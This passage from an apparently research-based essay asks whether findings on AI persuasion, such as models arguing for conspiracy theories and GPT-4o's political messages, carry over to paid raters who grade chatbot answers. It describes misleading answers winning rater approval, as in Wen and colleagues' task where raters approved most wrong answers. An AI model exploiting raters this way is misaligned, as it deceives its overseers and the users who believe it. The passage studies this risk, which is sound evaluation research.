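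However, these participants reported their own opinions, whereas a paid rater judges which answer is better, and style may matter much more for that judgment. Chatbot Arena voters tended to prefer very positive answers to neutral ones, but the more human tone that Boissin and colleagues tested didn't change what people believed. If this difference holds generally, rewriting answers in a neutral style would remove a real distortion from the ratings, but a misleading answer would still be about as harmful to the user who believes it.

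Some of the questions participants answered resemble grading. In the first conspiracy experiment, people rated the model's arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it argued for the theory and 3.84 when it argued against it, and the gap was similar in the second experiment. They rated the two versions about equally biased. Part of the gap may arise because everyone had picked a theory they found half plausible, so the more truthful model had to contradict them. Users who ask a chatbot about a suspicion they already have are in a similar position.

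Raters may also be more careful than participants. They can have search tools, more time and a bonus for accuracy, though the raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task had that bonus and still approved most of the wrong answers. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, people were more cautious about what they would say in public than about what they believed privately. After a model had argued against a theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. That proportion rose by at most 9 points after a model had argued for the theory, even with the models that had changed private beliefs the most. A rater who has to defend a verdict might be similarly cautious.

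Most raters see a single answer instead of a long conversation, which probably weakens the effect without removing it. In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, a 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, about two thirds as much as a conversation with the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

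The AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months. This fading matters for elections but does little to protect ratings, because raters grade an answer right after reading it.
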